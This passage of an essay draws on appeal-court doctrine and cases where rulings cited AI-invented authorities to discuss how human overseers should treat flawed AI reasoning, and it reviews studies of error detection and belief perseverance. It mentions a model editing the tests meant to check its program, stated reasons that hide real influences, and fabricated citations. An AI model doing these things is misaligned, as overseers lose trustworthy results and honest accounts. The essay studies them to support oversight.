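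Justice Hugo Black objected that the Court was only asking the Commission to use more words, and later events partly supported him. When the case returned in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the order. A second look can therefore become a search for a better defence of the first answer. The Court can accept that from an agency with authority to decide, but an overseer who wants to know whether an answer is true learns little if a model has only found a new way to defend it.

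Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that this treatment is unusual, since courts can uphold both laws and lower court judgments for reasons that the legislature or lower court didn't give. It also conflicts with the harmless-error rule for agencies. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley points out on Notice & Comment that the Court didn't mention *Chenery* when it decided *Sanders*, and didn't mention harmless error when it insisted on sending cases back in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023).

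The U.S. Supreme Court faced the conflict in April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids that their plans for keeping the products away from young people would be critical to their applications. It then rejected the applications without reading the plans. The FDA argued that not reading them was harmless because it had later read very similar plans from other companies and rejected their applications too.

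The lower court had held that an agency's error is harmless only if the law required the same decision anyway. The Supreme Court found this too strict. For example, a court need not send a case back if an agency has many sound findings to support its decision and only one bad one, and the error clearly didn't affect the result. But the Court also doubted the FDA's broader argument. It quoted with approval a judge's advice that courts should generally send a case back when an agency has relied on a bad reason, even if the agency may well reach the same result another way. It left the lower court to decide whether this error was harmless. *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) explains that proof that an agency would have decided the same way doesn't necessarily excuse the error.

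### Sending a decision back without cancelling it

When a court finds a serious error in an agency's decision, it usually cancels the decision ("vacatur") and sends the matter back to the agency ("remand"). Sometimes the court only remands, so the decision stays in force while the agency reconsiders it.

The best-known test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The court weighs how serious the fault is, including how likely the agency is to have chosen correctly, against the disruption from cancelling a decision that the agency might soon reinstate. In that case, the court found that the Commission hadn't adequately explained why it gave some nuclear companies relief from its fees and not others. But the Commission might well be able to explain its choices, and cancelling the fees would have forced it to refund money that it could probably never recover, so the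 court left the fees in place.

Some judges object that federal law tells courts to "set aside" unlawful decisions, and so doesn't allow them to leave one in force. Another objection is that an agency has little reason to hurry to correct its reasoning while its decision still applies. An overseer can address this practical problem by setting a date after which she will stop relying on an AI's answer unless someone has worked it out again.

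### Using these rules for an AI's answer

The examples in this table are invented, apart from the familiar triangle.

| Legal rule | A similar fault in an AI's reasoning | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless error | The trace misdates Pythagoras, but the calculation of the perimeter doesn't use the date | Keep the answer |
| Harmful error | An estimate of a building's cost uses the wrong floor area, and nothing else supports the estimate | Distrust it, and re-derive it if she needs an estimate |
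| Structural error | The model edited the tests that were supposed to check its program | Distrust the test results and run the original tests |
| Right result for the wrong reason | The model uses the wrong formula for a beam, but an engineer's own calculation gives the same size | Keep the answer because of the engineer's calculation |
| *Chenery* | A ranking of grant applications relies on a criterion that the funder never set | Have someone with authority to judge the applications rank them again |
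| Remand without vacatur | A hospital rota has a flawed justification, but cancelling it would leave tonight's wards without nurses | Keep it for now, and re-derive it by a set date |

The choice between *Gowran* and *Chenery* depends on what kind of answer the model gave. The answer to a sum, or a figure for the strength of a beam, is right or wrong regardless of the reasoning behind it, so anyone who can prove it may keep it. There may be no correct ranking of grant applications apart from the judgment of the people responsible for it. If the model's reasons for a ranking fail, an overseer who supplies better ones is making a new ranking, and she should do that only if ranking the applications is her job.

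The burden of proof can depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an error changed the model's answer. If the answer is a choice of restaurant, she can follow *Sanders* and keep it until someone shows that the error mattered. If it is a dose of chemotherapy, she should follow *Chapman* and not use it until someone shows that the error made no difference. It also makes sense to place the burden on whoever has the evidence. For example, a company that sells an AI system and withholds its raw reasoning can test the effect of a faulty step more easily than its customers can.

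### Where the comparison breaks down

The error in a legal appeal usually comes from someone other than the decision maker. When a judge wrongly admits a shoe print, we learn nothing about how well the jurors weigh evidence. Likewise, we learn nothing about a model's ability from an error that a researcher plants in its trace. But an error the model makes itself is a sign that the problem may be too hard for it, so an overseer who asked only whether the faulty step affected the answer could end up too confident.

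Courts also protect things other than accuracy. A defendant convicted by a biased judge gets a new trial even if there is no doubt about his guilt, because everyone has a right to an impartial judge and people would lose confidence in courts that ignored that right. A model has no comparable right to have its answer respected, and an overseer can replace a wrong answer with her own. But the people affected by the answer may have rights. If an AI system refuses an applicant a benefit on the basis of a stranger's file, the applicant may be entitled to a proper decision even if the refusal would have been correct. Judges must weigh some of the same concerns when they find that a ruling cites cases an AI system invented.

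Criminal appeals are also one-sided, since American prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. Appeal judges therefore find errors that led to wrongful convictions but not those that let guilty people go free. The law accepts this partly because it treats convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. An overseer who likewise checked only the answers that went against her would introduce the bias of selective auditing, and she might not have the same justification.

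Finally, courts can usually assume that somebody actually had the reasons an official states. In *White Lion*, the e-cigarette companies suspected that the FDA had secretly followed an internal memo that called the lack of certain studies a "fatal flaw". The FDA said that its internal memos had played no role, and the Court accepted this because judges investigate whether an agency's account is true only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". But in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived.

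An overseer has less reason to give a model this benefit of the doubt, because models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. Even when officials have unstated motives, they have adopted the reasons they publish and must defend them in court. A model's stated reasons may have had no effect on its answer. An overseer who follows *Chenery* and judges the answer only on those reasons can decide whether they justify it. To find out where the answer came from, she may still need to remove a suspected influence and ask the model again.

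## What have courts done with rulings that rested on AI-invented cases?

Between June 2025 and October 2026, American appeals courts reviewed at least five disputes in which a trial judge had signed an order citing cases that don't exist. They let one ruling stand, overturned one, and sent three back for a new decision.

In four of the five, a lawyer for one side had written the order. Judges commonly rule, have a lawyer put the ruling into writing, and then sign the draft. So a lawyer who drafts with an AI system and doesn't check its citations can put an invented case into the court's own reasons.

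### Orders written by a party's lawyer

Nimat Shahid's husband divorced her in Georgia in 2022 by publishing a notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. She had moved to Texas, and later asked the court to reopen the case, saying he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the order appeared to have been prepared by the husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The filings looked like the work of generative AI, but the court made no finding about who or what had invented the cases.

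Nobody had supplied a transcript of the hearing, and the appeal would normally have failed for that reason, because without a transcript an appeal court presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The invented cases rebutted that presumption. The judges said they couldn't meaningfully review the ruling, so they vacated it and ordered a new hearing. They didn't decide whether the husband had searched properly, and the divorce itself stayed in place. An overseer often presumes, in a similar way, that the work she can't see from a model with a good record is in order, and an invented source is a reason to stop presuming that.

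The ruling that an appeals court upheld concerned a dog named Kyra. Torres Campos wanted to share custody of her, and his former partner, Munoz, refused. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* quotes the March 2026 opinion at length. Munoz's lawyer, her cousin, cited two cases, *Twigg* and *Teegarden*, to argue that courts must consider the emotional stability of the people involved. *Twigg* doesn't exist, and the real *Teegarden* has a different citation and concerns spousal support. Munoz had found *Twigg* in a blogger's article on Reddit. Her lawyer later conceded that she might have got false information about both cases from AI tools, though it isn't clear whether an AI system invented *Twigg*.

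The court commissioner who heard the case refused visits and told Torres Campos's own lawyer to write the order. The lawyer included both citations, and the commissioner approved the order. The lawyer didn't point out that the cases were invented until the appeal.

The California Court of Appeal agreed that the commissioner had made an error. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, a law firm's commentary, quotes the court's holding that a court abuses its discretion if it relies "in material part on fictional case authorities". But the court let the order stand because Torres Campos had forfeited the complaint, meaning he had lost the right to make it. His lawyer had submitted the order without checking the citations or objecting to them. The court could have overlooked this, but it declined to excuse her breach of duty. Because the order survived on forfeiture,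 the decision doesn't confirm that the order was right.

Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes how *Twigg* gained credibility as it passed from the blog to a family dinner and into the legal system. When Munoz's lawyer cited it again on appeal, she said she had assumed someone had already vetted it because it was in the official record. But it had entered that record through her own client's statement. Doyle's truth maintenance system rejects this kind of circular support.

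In Georgia, a prosecutor's unchecked citations delayed an appeal against a murder conviction. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. According to the state Supreme Court's opinion of 5 May 2026 (*Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, on FindLaw), an assistant district attorney used AI software to draft the state's briefs and the proposed order denying Payne's request. When the judges first asked the prosecutor about the false citations, she said she didn't believe they had been in the version she submitted. A week after the judges ordered a written explanation, she admitted using AI and not verifying its citations.

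The justices vacated the order denying Payne a new trial because it contained so many invented or misattributed citations. They told the trial court to issue a new order without such citations, and barred lawyers for both sides from preparing it. They didn't consider her arguments for a new trial or whether genuine cases would have supported the denial. Her convictions remain in place in the meantime.

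The court also suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and admonished the district attorney's office. Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, dissented only from that admonishment, and no justice wanted to keep the order. LaGrua argued that the district attorney must be able to rely on her staff and had already apologised, disciplined the prosecutor and promised new policies. The majority replied that it had admonished the office, not the district attorney personally.

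A month later, the Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with a similar order in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. Black former school principals had sued a school district for race discrimination, and their lawyer had drafted the trial court's order. In *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, Berman quotes the appeals court's list of the order's faults. The order relied on at least one invented case, misquoted real ones, ignored binding Georgia precedent, and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination.

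This time the judges answered a disputed question themselves. They overturned the order and found the district immune from some of the claims, Elletson (2026) reports in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*. Immunity is largely a question of law, so appeal judges can work out the answer from genuine statutes and precedents. Because the order contained so many other mistakes, the decision doesn't show what they would have done if an invented case had been the only one.

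### An order from the judge's own chambers

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* blocking a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that it doesn't contain, and claimed without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes. It also cited sworn statements from four people who, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist". Wingate later explained that one of his law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI tool, while drafting the order, and that the draft had reached the public docket without the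 usual review.

The state pointed out errors in the order two days after it appeared. Wingate replaced it with a corrected version that had the original date, and he refused to restore the first version to the record. He called the mistakes clerical. According to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he relied on the principle that courts may correct inadvertent errors "without affecting the substance of the ruling".

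Wingate's corrected order removed the false parties and quotations and reached the same result, but it still cited in support *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a supposed 1974 federal appeals decision that does not exist. Reporters from Mississippi Today searched for the case in 2025 and could not find it, according to their article carried by News From The States. An overseer who has a model correct only the errors she has noticed may likewise get a text with the same conclusion and fewer visible faults.

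Wingate then issued a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while a lawsuit continues. Mississippi appealed. It also asked for a different judge, according to Vance and Bose (2026) in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision.

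On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, notes that the court calls reassignment an extraordinary power and rarely uses it. The panel found that the case met both of its tests for reassignment. All three judges agreed on the result, although Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which set out what would happen next.

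The panel did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. Its majority gave both the inventions in the July order and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent as reasons for its decision, so it is unclear whether the inventions alone would have been enough to undo the later injunction.

### Should an invented case always require reversal?

A month before the decision about the dog, James Mixon, managing attorney at a California appeal court, argued in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026) that California courts should treat fabricated authority as reversible error in itself, without asking whether it harmed the losing side. Courts would then treat it like structural errors such as trial before a biased judge. The title refers to the tipsy coachman rule. Mixon's objection is that appeal judges can't review a decision that rests on cases that don't exist,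 because they can't trust the legal basis the trial judge used.

*Shahid* fits this argument well. Both cases cited in the order were fictitious and there was no transcript, so the judges had little left to review. An automatic rule would also give trial judges and winning lawyers a strong reason to look up every citation. Watkins also quotes a 2023 federal opinion on other harms from fake cases, including the time and money the opposing side spends exposing them.

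Appeal courts have good reason to ask about prejudice instead. Suppose an order relies on nine genuine cases and one invented one, and the invented case supports a rule that nobody disputes. A new hearing would cost both sides money and almost certainly end the same way. The appeal judges may also be able to look up the actual law themselves, as they did in *Henry County*.

Automatic reversal could also reward a losing party who noticed a fake case in a draft order but kept quiet and saved it for the appeal. Similar tactics by lawyers led Congress to adopt the harmless-error rule in 1919. Courts could follow Mixon's rule and still address this problem if they kept the forfeiture rule alongside it. They could then refuse to hear a complaint that came too late, as the California court did, without asking whether the error had done any harm.

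Mixon's argument is strongest when the ruling depended on findings of fact or on the trial judge's discretion, which appeal judges can't easily reconstruct, and weaker when the dispute is about a point of law. A compromise would be to presume that an invented case did harm and let the side defending the order prove otherwise. The question at the Fifth Circuit hearing, whether the judges could be confident that the citations had *not* mattered, implied a similar presumption.

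An overseer can use the same presumption. If a model recommends a drug and one of its six cited trials doesn't exist, she can remove that trial and see whether the other five support the recommendation. She has to look up those five first, because an invented source suggests that nobody checked the rest. In *Payne*, the court asked about nine citations in the order, and the prosecutor then identified twelve more bad citations in her own trial court filings.

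### Keep it, or have it decided again

| Case | What was invented | Who wrote the order | What happened to the ruling | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | Both cases cited | Apparently the husband's lawyer, whose side won | Vacated | The same court, after a new hearing |
| *Torres Campos* | One case, plus a wrong citation for an irrelevant one | The losing side's lawyer | Kept | Nobody |
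| *Payne* | Several cases; others were real but misattributed | The prosecutor, whose side won | Vacated | The same court, in an order that neither side may draft |
| *Henry County* | At least one case | The principals' lawyer | Overturned | The appeal court ruled on immunity itself |
| *Fitch* | Parties, statements, quotations and a case | The judge's chambers, with AI help from a clerk | Injunction vacated | A different judge |

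Keeping the ruling takes the least effort, and in *Torres Campos* it put the loss on the side whose lawyer could have prevented it. But it didn't establish whether Torres Campos should see the dog.

Sending the matter back to the same court uses what that court already knows. But a judge who has refused a new trial once may look for real cases that support refusing it again, as the Securities and Exchange Commission found new reasons for its old order after *Chenery*. The instructions in *Payne* stop the prosecutor from supplying the reasons, but the court could still comply by reaching the same result with genuine citations. *Shahid* requires more, because the trial court must hold a new hearing before it rules.

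A different judge has no earlier ruling to defend, but has to learn the case from the beginning. The new judge in Mississippi won't start entirely from scratch, because the Fifth Circuit's opinion includes ten pages on how to read the statute and which law to apply. That guidance should prevent some of the old mistakes, but if the new judge reads the statute as the panel did, their agreement will be weak evidence that the panel was right.

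Vacating a ruling leaves the question open, but it can still change what happens in the meantime. Payne remains convicted and Shahid remains divorced, but Mississippi can enforce its law again even though no court has finally decided whether it is valid. An overseer who suspends an AI's conclusion should therefore find out what will happen by default. If she sets aside a model's fraud flag on a payment because its reasoning cites a nonexistent transaction, the bank may release the money that afternoon.

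These five decisions can't show how often a ruling that cites an invented case is right. Only *Henry County* settled any of the underlying dispute, and the trial court had decided that part wrongly. The five decisions also can't show how often judges catch invented cases before signing, because a draft that a judge corrects in time gives nobody a reason to appeal.

In all five cases, a human judge had adopted the reasoning as the court's own, and that judge may have had grounds that never appeared in the text. The commissioner in the dog case ruled at the hearing, before anyone drafted the order, so the citations might have been added afterwards to justify the ruling. But *Twigg* was already in Munoz's papers by then, so it might equally have influenced the ruling. When an appeal court sends a case back, it can expect a person responsible for the result to read the evidence and state reasons.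 Nobody is responsible for an AI's answer in that way until an overseer decides to rely on it, and if the trace cites a case that doesn't exist, the answer may have no better reason behind it.

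## Do people change their minds when an AI's reasoning is shown to be wrong?

People who notice a flaw in an AI's reasoning usually think less of its answer, but many don't notice the flaw. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 800 online workers in the United States. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI model's step-by-step argument and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some arguments were sound. In others, the researchers had left out a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

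Of the readers shown a flawed argument, 39 per cent noticed a missing step, compared with 69 per cent for a contradiction and 66 per cent for an invented detail. About 16 per cent of those who read a sound argument also reported an error. Readers who missed a planted flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as readers of sound arguments did (4.08 against 4.21). Those who reported the flaw averaged 3.30, although some of them may have looked harder for an error because they already disliked the verdict. Trust in the system and agreement with the verdict were strongly correlated (0.82).

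Some participants saw the right verdict on a situation and others saw the wrong one. A verdict counted as right if it matched the label in a public set of moral scenarios, where each label reflects the consensus of its labellers.

| Reasoning | Right verdict: reported an error | Right verdict: agreement | Wrong verdict: reported an error | Wrong verdict: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 5.86 | 27% | 2.54 |
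| Step left out | 31% | 5.15 | 48% | 2.81 |
| Contradiction added | 55% | 4.62 | 82% | 2.45 |
| Detail invented | 51% | 4.68 | 78% | 2.07 |

Readers were nearly seven times as likely to report an error in sound reasoning when the verdict was wrong as when it was right. AI models used as checkers similarly find faults in sound reasoning that conflicts with an answer they were given. Readers also caught more of the planted flaws when the verdict was wrong, because they were more willing to report an error when they disagreed. Adding a contradiction raised the share who reported an error by 51 percentage points when the verdict was right and by 55 when it was wrong, so readers were about equally good at telling flawed arguments from sound ones in both cases.

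A confident tone made readers less critical. When the wording was neutral, 47.0 per cent reported an error, compared with 40.5 per cent when it included words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Tone had no measurable effect on agreement or trust.

### When an explanation contradicts its own answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and responses from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half.

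People agreed with Theta's wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself, and about 73 per cent when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have done little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation. They should have reduced agreement much further, because each self-contradictory explanation contained a fact that refuted the answer (a rebutting defeater). However, only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, and people may have found those wrong answers more or less plausible than the others for unrelated reasons.

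The benefit may also be fragile. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a study in which an AI's inconsistent explanations affected secondary measures of reliance but not how often people answered correctly.

None of Theta's right answers had a contradictory explanation, so Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether contradictions also made people less likely to accept right answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which some right decisions had flawed explanations. Most participants tried to reconcile the explanation with the decision rather than immediately doubt the decision. In a clinical setting, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that when the advice was right, written explanations were associated with better human performance, even if they were comparatively poor. When the advice was wrong,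 a comparatively good explanation made people 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the advice than no explanation did.

Explanations can help people spot an AI's wrong answers when the question includes the information they need. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which mostly require reasoning from a given text. Those who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5 per cent of the time, while those who also saw its explanation were right 72.5 per cent of the time. The AI alone scored 60 per cent. People who saw the explanations still corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

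### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists have found that people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless, an effect called belief perseverance. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) had 204 female students try to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them false reports of success or failure. The researchers then explained that they had decided the results in advance and at random. The students accepted this, but the false results still influenced how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future.

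Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found the same with beliefs about the world. In their second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half the students read that the successful firefighter had preferred risky choices on a test, and the other half read that the successful firefighter had preferred cautious ones. The researchers later told some students that both firefighters were fictitious. All the students then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new test questions. The table gives the percentage for good firefighters minus the percentage for bad ones.

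| Group | Read that the risk-taker succeeded | Read that the cautious one succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were fictitious | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Forty-five per cent of the gap remained, and 84 per cent remained among students who had first written an explanation of the pattern. The gap would have closed if the students had gone back to what they believed before. Each cell of the table had only ten students, but an earlier experiment with 70 students also found that beliefs persisted after the evidence for them was gone.

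Anderson and colleagues think that explaining a belief gives people a new reason to hold it. A student who has worked out that firefighters need the nerve to enter a burning building no longer needs the two cases to support the belief. Forgetting, which Harman used to explain such persistence, is an unlikely cause here because the students had read the cases in the same session. Keeping the belief can be reasonable if the fictitious cases reminded a student of real evidence. But the students' beliefs had shifted in opposite directions depending on which cases they read, so they can't all have been right.

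These experiments didn't involve AI, but they may still apply to it. An AI's answer usually comes with an explanation, and an overseer may still find that explanation plausible after the evidence for it has been discredited. However, the students wrote their own explanations, and reading someone else's may have a weaker effect.

### Corrections that only partly work

Research on news reports has found a similar problem, called the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes a typical test. People read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later read that they did not. When researchers ask what could have caused the explosions at the warehouse, people still tend to mention the liquids. The correction usually makes such answers less common, but they often remain more common than among people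 who never read the original claim. The effect occurs even in people who remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

A correction works better if it supplies an alternative explanation. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, who made the warehouse story well known in 1994, found that readers relied less on the claim about flammable liquids when the correction gave another cause for the fire. Repeating the original claim while correcting it also helps. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study, readers who were reminded of the retracted claim in this way relied on it less and remembered the alternative cause better.

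Suppose the overseer who ordered 900 heaters withdraws the model's forecast. She could write, "The model forecast 900, but it counted returned heaters as sales. Without them, the same calculation gives 640." That would be better than "Please disregard the forecast," which gives her colleagues nothing to replace the number with. If she doesn't have a corrected figure, she can still explain the mistake and say that nobody knows the right number yet. She shouldn't invent a replacement to make the correction more effective, because the firefighter experiments suggest that people may keep believing a plausible story even after she withdraws it.

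Thorough corrections sometimes remove most of a false belief. In *Unringing the bell*, 52 per cent of participants in a false-memory study believed that a fictitious event had happened to them, but only 6.8 per cent did after the researchers explained the deception. *Debriefing works* found that belief in fake news stories had fallen a week after a detailed explanation. *Did he or didn't he?* reports that the evidence is also mixed on whether retracted information continues to influence people's impressions of others. So an overseer should expect a retracted answer to keep some influence, but she can't assume that the warehouse-fire experiments show how much.

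### Rejecting a right answer after one slip

An overseer can also overreact to an error. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided forecasting algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than human forecasters. They called this "algorithm aversion". Other researchers have found the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer advice from a computer. Much of this research concerns numerical forecasts or simple recommendations, so it doesn't show how people react to one bad step in an otherwise sensible argument.

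People reject a good deal of correct AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials, and in about two thirds of those it had been right. They rejected wrong advice more often than right advice (about 39 per cent against 28 per cent), but there was three times as much right advice to reject. They made the right choice about 64 per cent of the time, and would have done better by always following the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found no evidence that people who consulted a language model were more accurate than the model alone.

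These studies don't show that a visible error caused the rejections. The study using moral scenarios comes closer. A contradiction in the reasoning lowered agreement with right verdicts from 5.86 to 4.62, a substantial fall that still left agreement above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers had planted the same kinds of flaw behind right and wrong verdicts, so a flaw should only have returned readers to their opinion of the behaviour before they read the argument. No group saw the verdict without an argument, so we can't tell whether agreement fell to that level, stayed above it or dropped below it.

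So far, there is stronger evidence that people miss errors in an AI's reasoning than that they overreact to them. Most participants in these studies were students or online workers with little at stake, so people who oversee AI for a living may behave differently.

### Procedures that could help

An overseer should write down what she thinks of the argument before she learns whether its conclusion is welcome. If possible, someone else should remove the final answer and any earlier statement of it, and she should mark each step as sound, faulty or unclear before seeing what was removed. None of these studies tested this procedure, but the higher rate of false alarms for wrong verdicts in the moral scenarios is a good reason to try it. Many arguments reveal their conclusion early, and those should go to a colleague who has no preference about which answer is right.

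Park and colleagues instead suggest checking the reasoning more closely when the reader disagrees with the model. On its own, that would be selective auditing, and their own results suggest that readers are most likely to overlook errors behind verdicts they accept.

Recording her own answer, and how confident she is in it, before reading the AI's gives a reader something to return to if the argument fails, but it won't make her resistant to a bad argument. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw the AI's advice. Among those with no experience of AI who saw written explanations, 76.7 per cent switched when the advice was right and they were wrong, and 73.3 per cent switched when the AI was wrong.

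It also makes sense to ask specifically whether the argument leaves out a necessary step. Readers usually missed such gaps, which Park and colleagues found in more than half of the AI-written arguments that had no planted errors. When AI models did the checking, giving them a list of possible error types raised the share of gaps they caught from 31 to 79 per cent, with no increase in false alarms. Nobody has shown that such a list helps people as much.

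Another option is to ask for the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. People who read only an argument for the answer accepted about 58 per cent of the wrong answers, while those who read arguments on both sides accepted about 47 per cent. Those who read both sides also accepted fewer right answers, 68 per cent instead of 75. With 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

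When an overseer corrects an error that colleagues have already relied on, she can warn them that the old answer may still affect their thinking. Ross and colleagues found that explaining belief perseverance to participants generally removed their false beliefs about their own ability.

Overseers also need to find out how often the answers they accept are right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate AI went on to persuade them 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the accurate AI and 48 per cent for the inaccurate one, so people trusted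 the inaccurate AI at least as much. An organisation can provide this feedback by mixing questions with known answers into an overseer's ordinary work and telling her soon afterwards which of the AI's answers she was wrong to accept or reject.

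## Should the answer be repaired, asked for again or worked out afresh?

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries never match. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Nobody then knew whether the theorem was true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

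An overseer who has confirmed an error and still needs an answer has four options. She can correct the faulty step and follow the argument from there to its conclusion, show the model its error and ask it to try again, collect new attempts that start without the earlier reasoning, or use an independent method. In mathematics, the independent method may be a formal proof that a computer checks line by line.

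### Mending the faulty step

Repairing the answer takes little work when the overseer knows the correct version of the flawed step and the later steps can use it. In the ticket trace, replacing 44 with 42 immediately gives 48 euros.

Kempe's proof was harder to mend. Kempe set aside a country with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map, and then freed a colour for that country by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. With five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap works alone, but Heawood drew a map on which making both gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. That map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's argument but not the theorem. Heawood also showed that the sound part of the argument proves that five colours are always enough. A mended argument may therefore support only a weaker conclusion, and an overseer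 has to check whether the weaker conclusion is enough for her needs.

Some arguments can't be repaired quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model about 372 unsolved mathematics problems. A day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't fix it, which suggests that it had no repair ready for the three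 it withdrew. The withdrawals left the three results unproved, but the sign error didn't show that any of them was false.

Small models are bad at correcting their own wrong steps. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on mathematics problems that each model solved in some attempts but not others. Theron cut off flawed solutions just after the first wrong step and let the model continue. In one version, Theron first added a sentence telling the model that the step seemed to contain an error. The last column, calculated from Theron's counts, shows how often the models' original attempts at such problems were right.

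| Model | Right after continuing without a warning | Right after a warning about the step | Right in the original attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 37% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 35% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 7% | 13% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 43% | 60% |

Three of the four models recovered from fewer than 40 per cent of their errors, even when they had the error's location. Phi-4 did slightly better, but Theron could test it on only 25 flawed solutions. The comparison with the last column is rough, because flawed solutions come more often from the harder problems. Still, it suggests that a small model is more likely to succeed by starting again than by carrying on from a bad step.

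Warnings about sound steps did harm. Theron told the models to re-examine their work whenever a confidence rating in the text fell below 50 per cent, then gave some sound steps a rating of 10 per cent. Llama then reached the right answer 53 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when sound steps were rated 95 per cent. Theron calculated that at least 59 per cent of the warnings would have to be correct for Llama to benefit overall, but only 28 per cent for Qwen. Four of the eight checkers that Yeadon and colleagues tested on physics traces would fall short of Llama's threshold, even though they only had to recognise that a trace contained an error somewhere.

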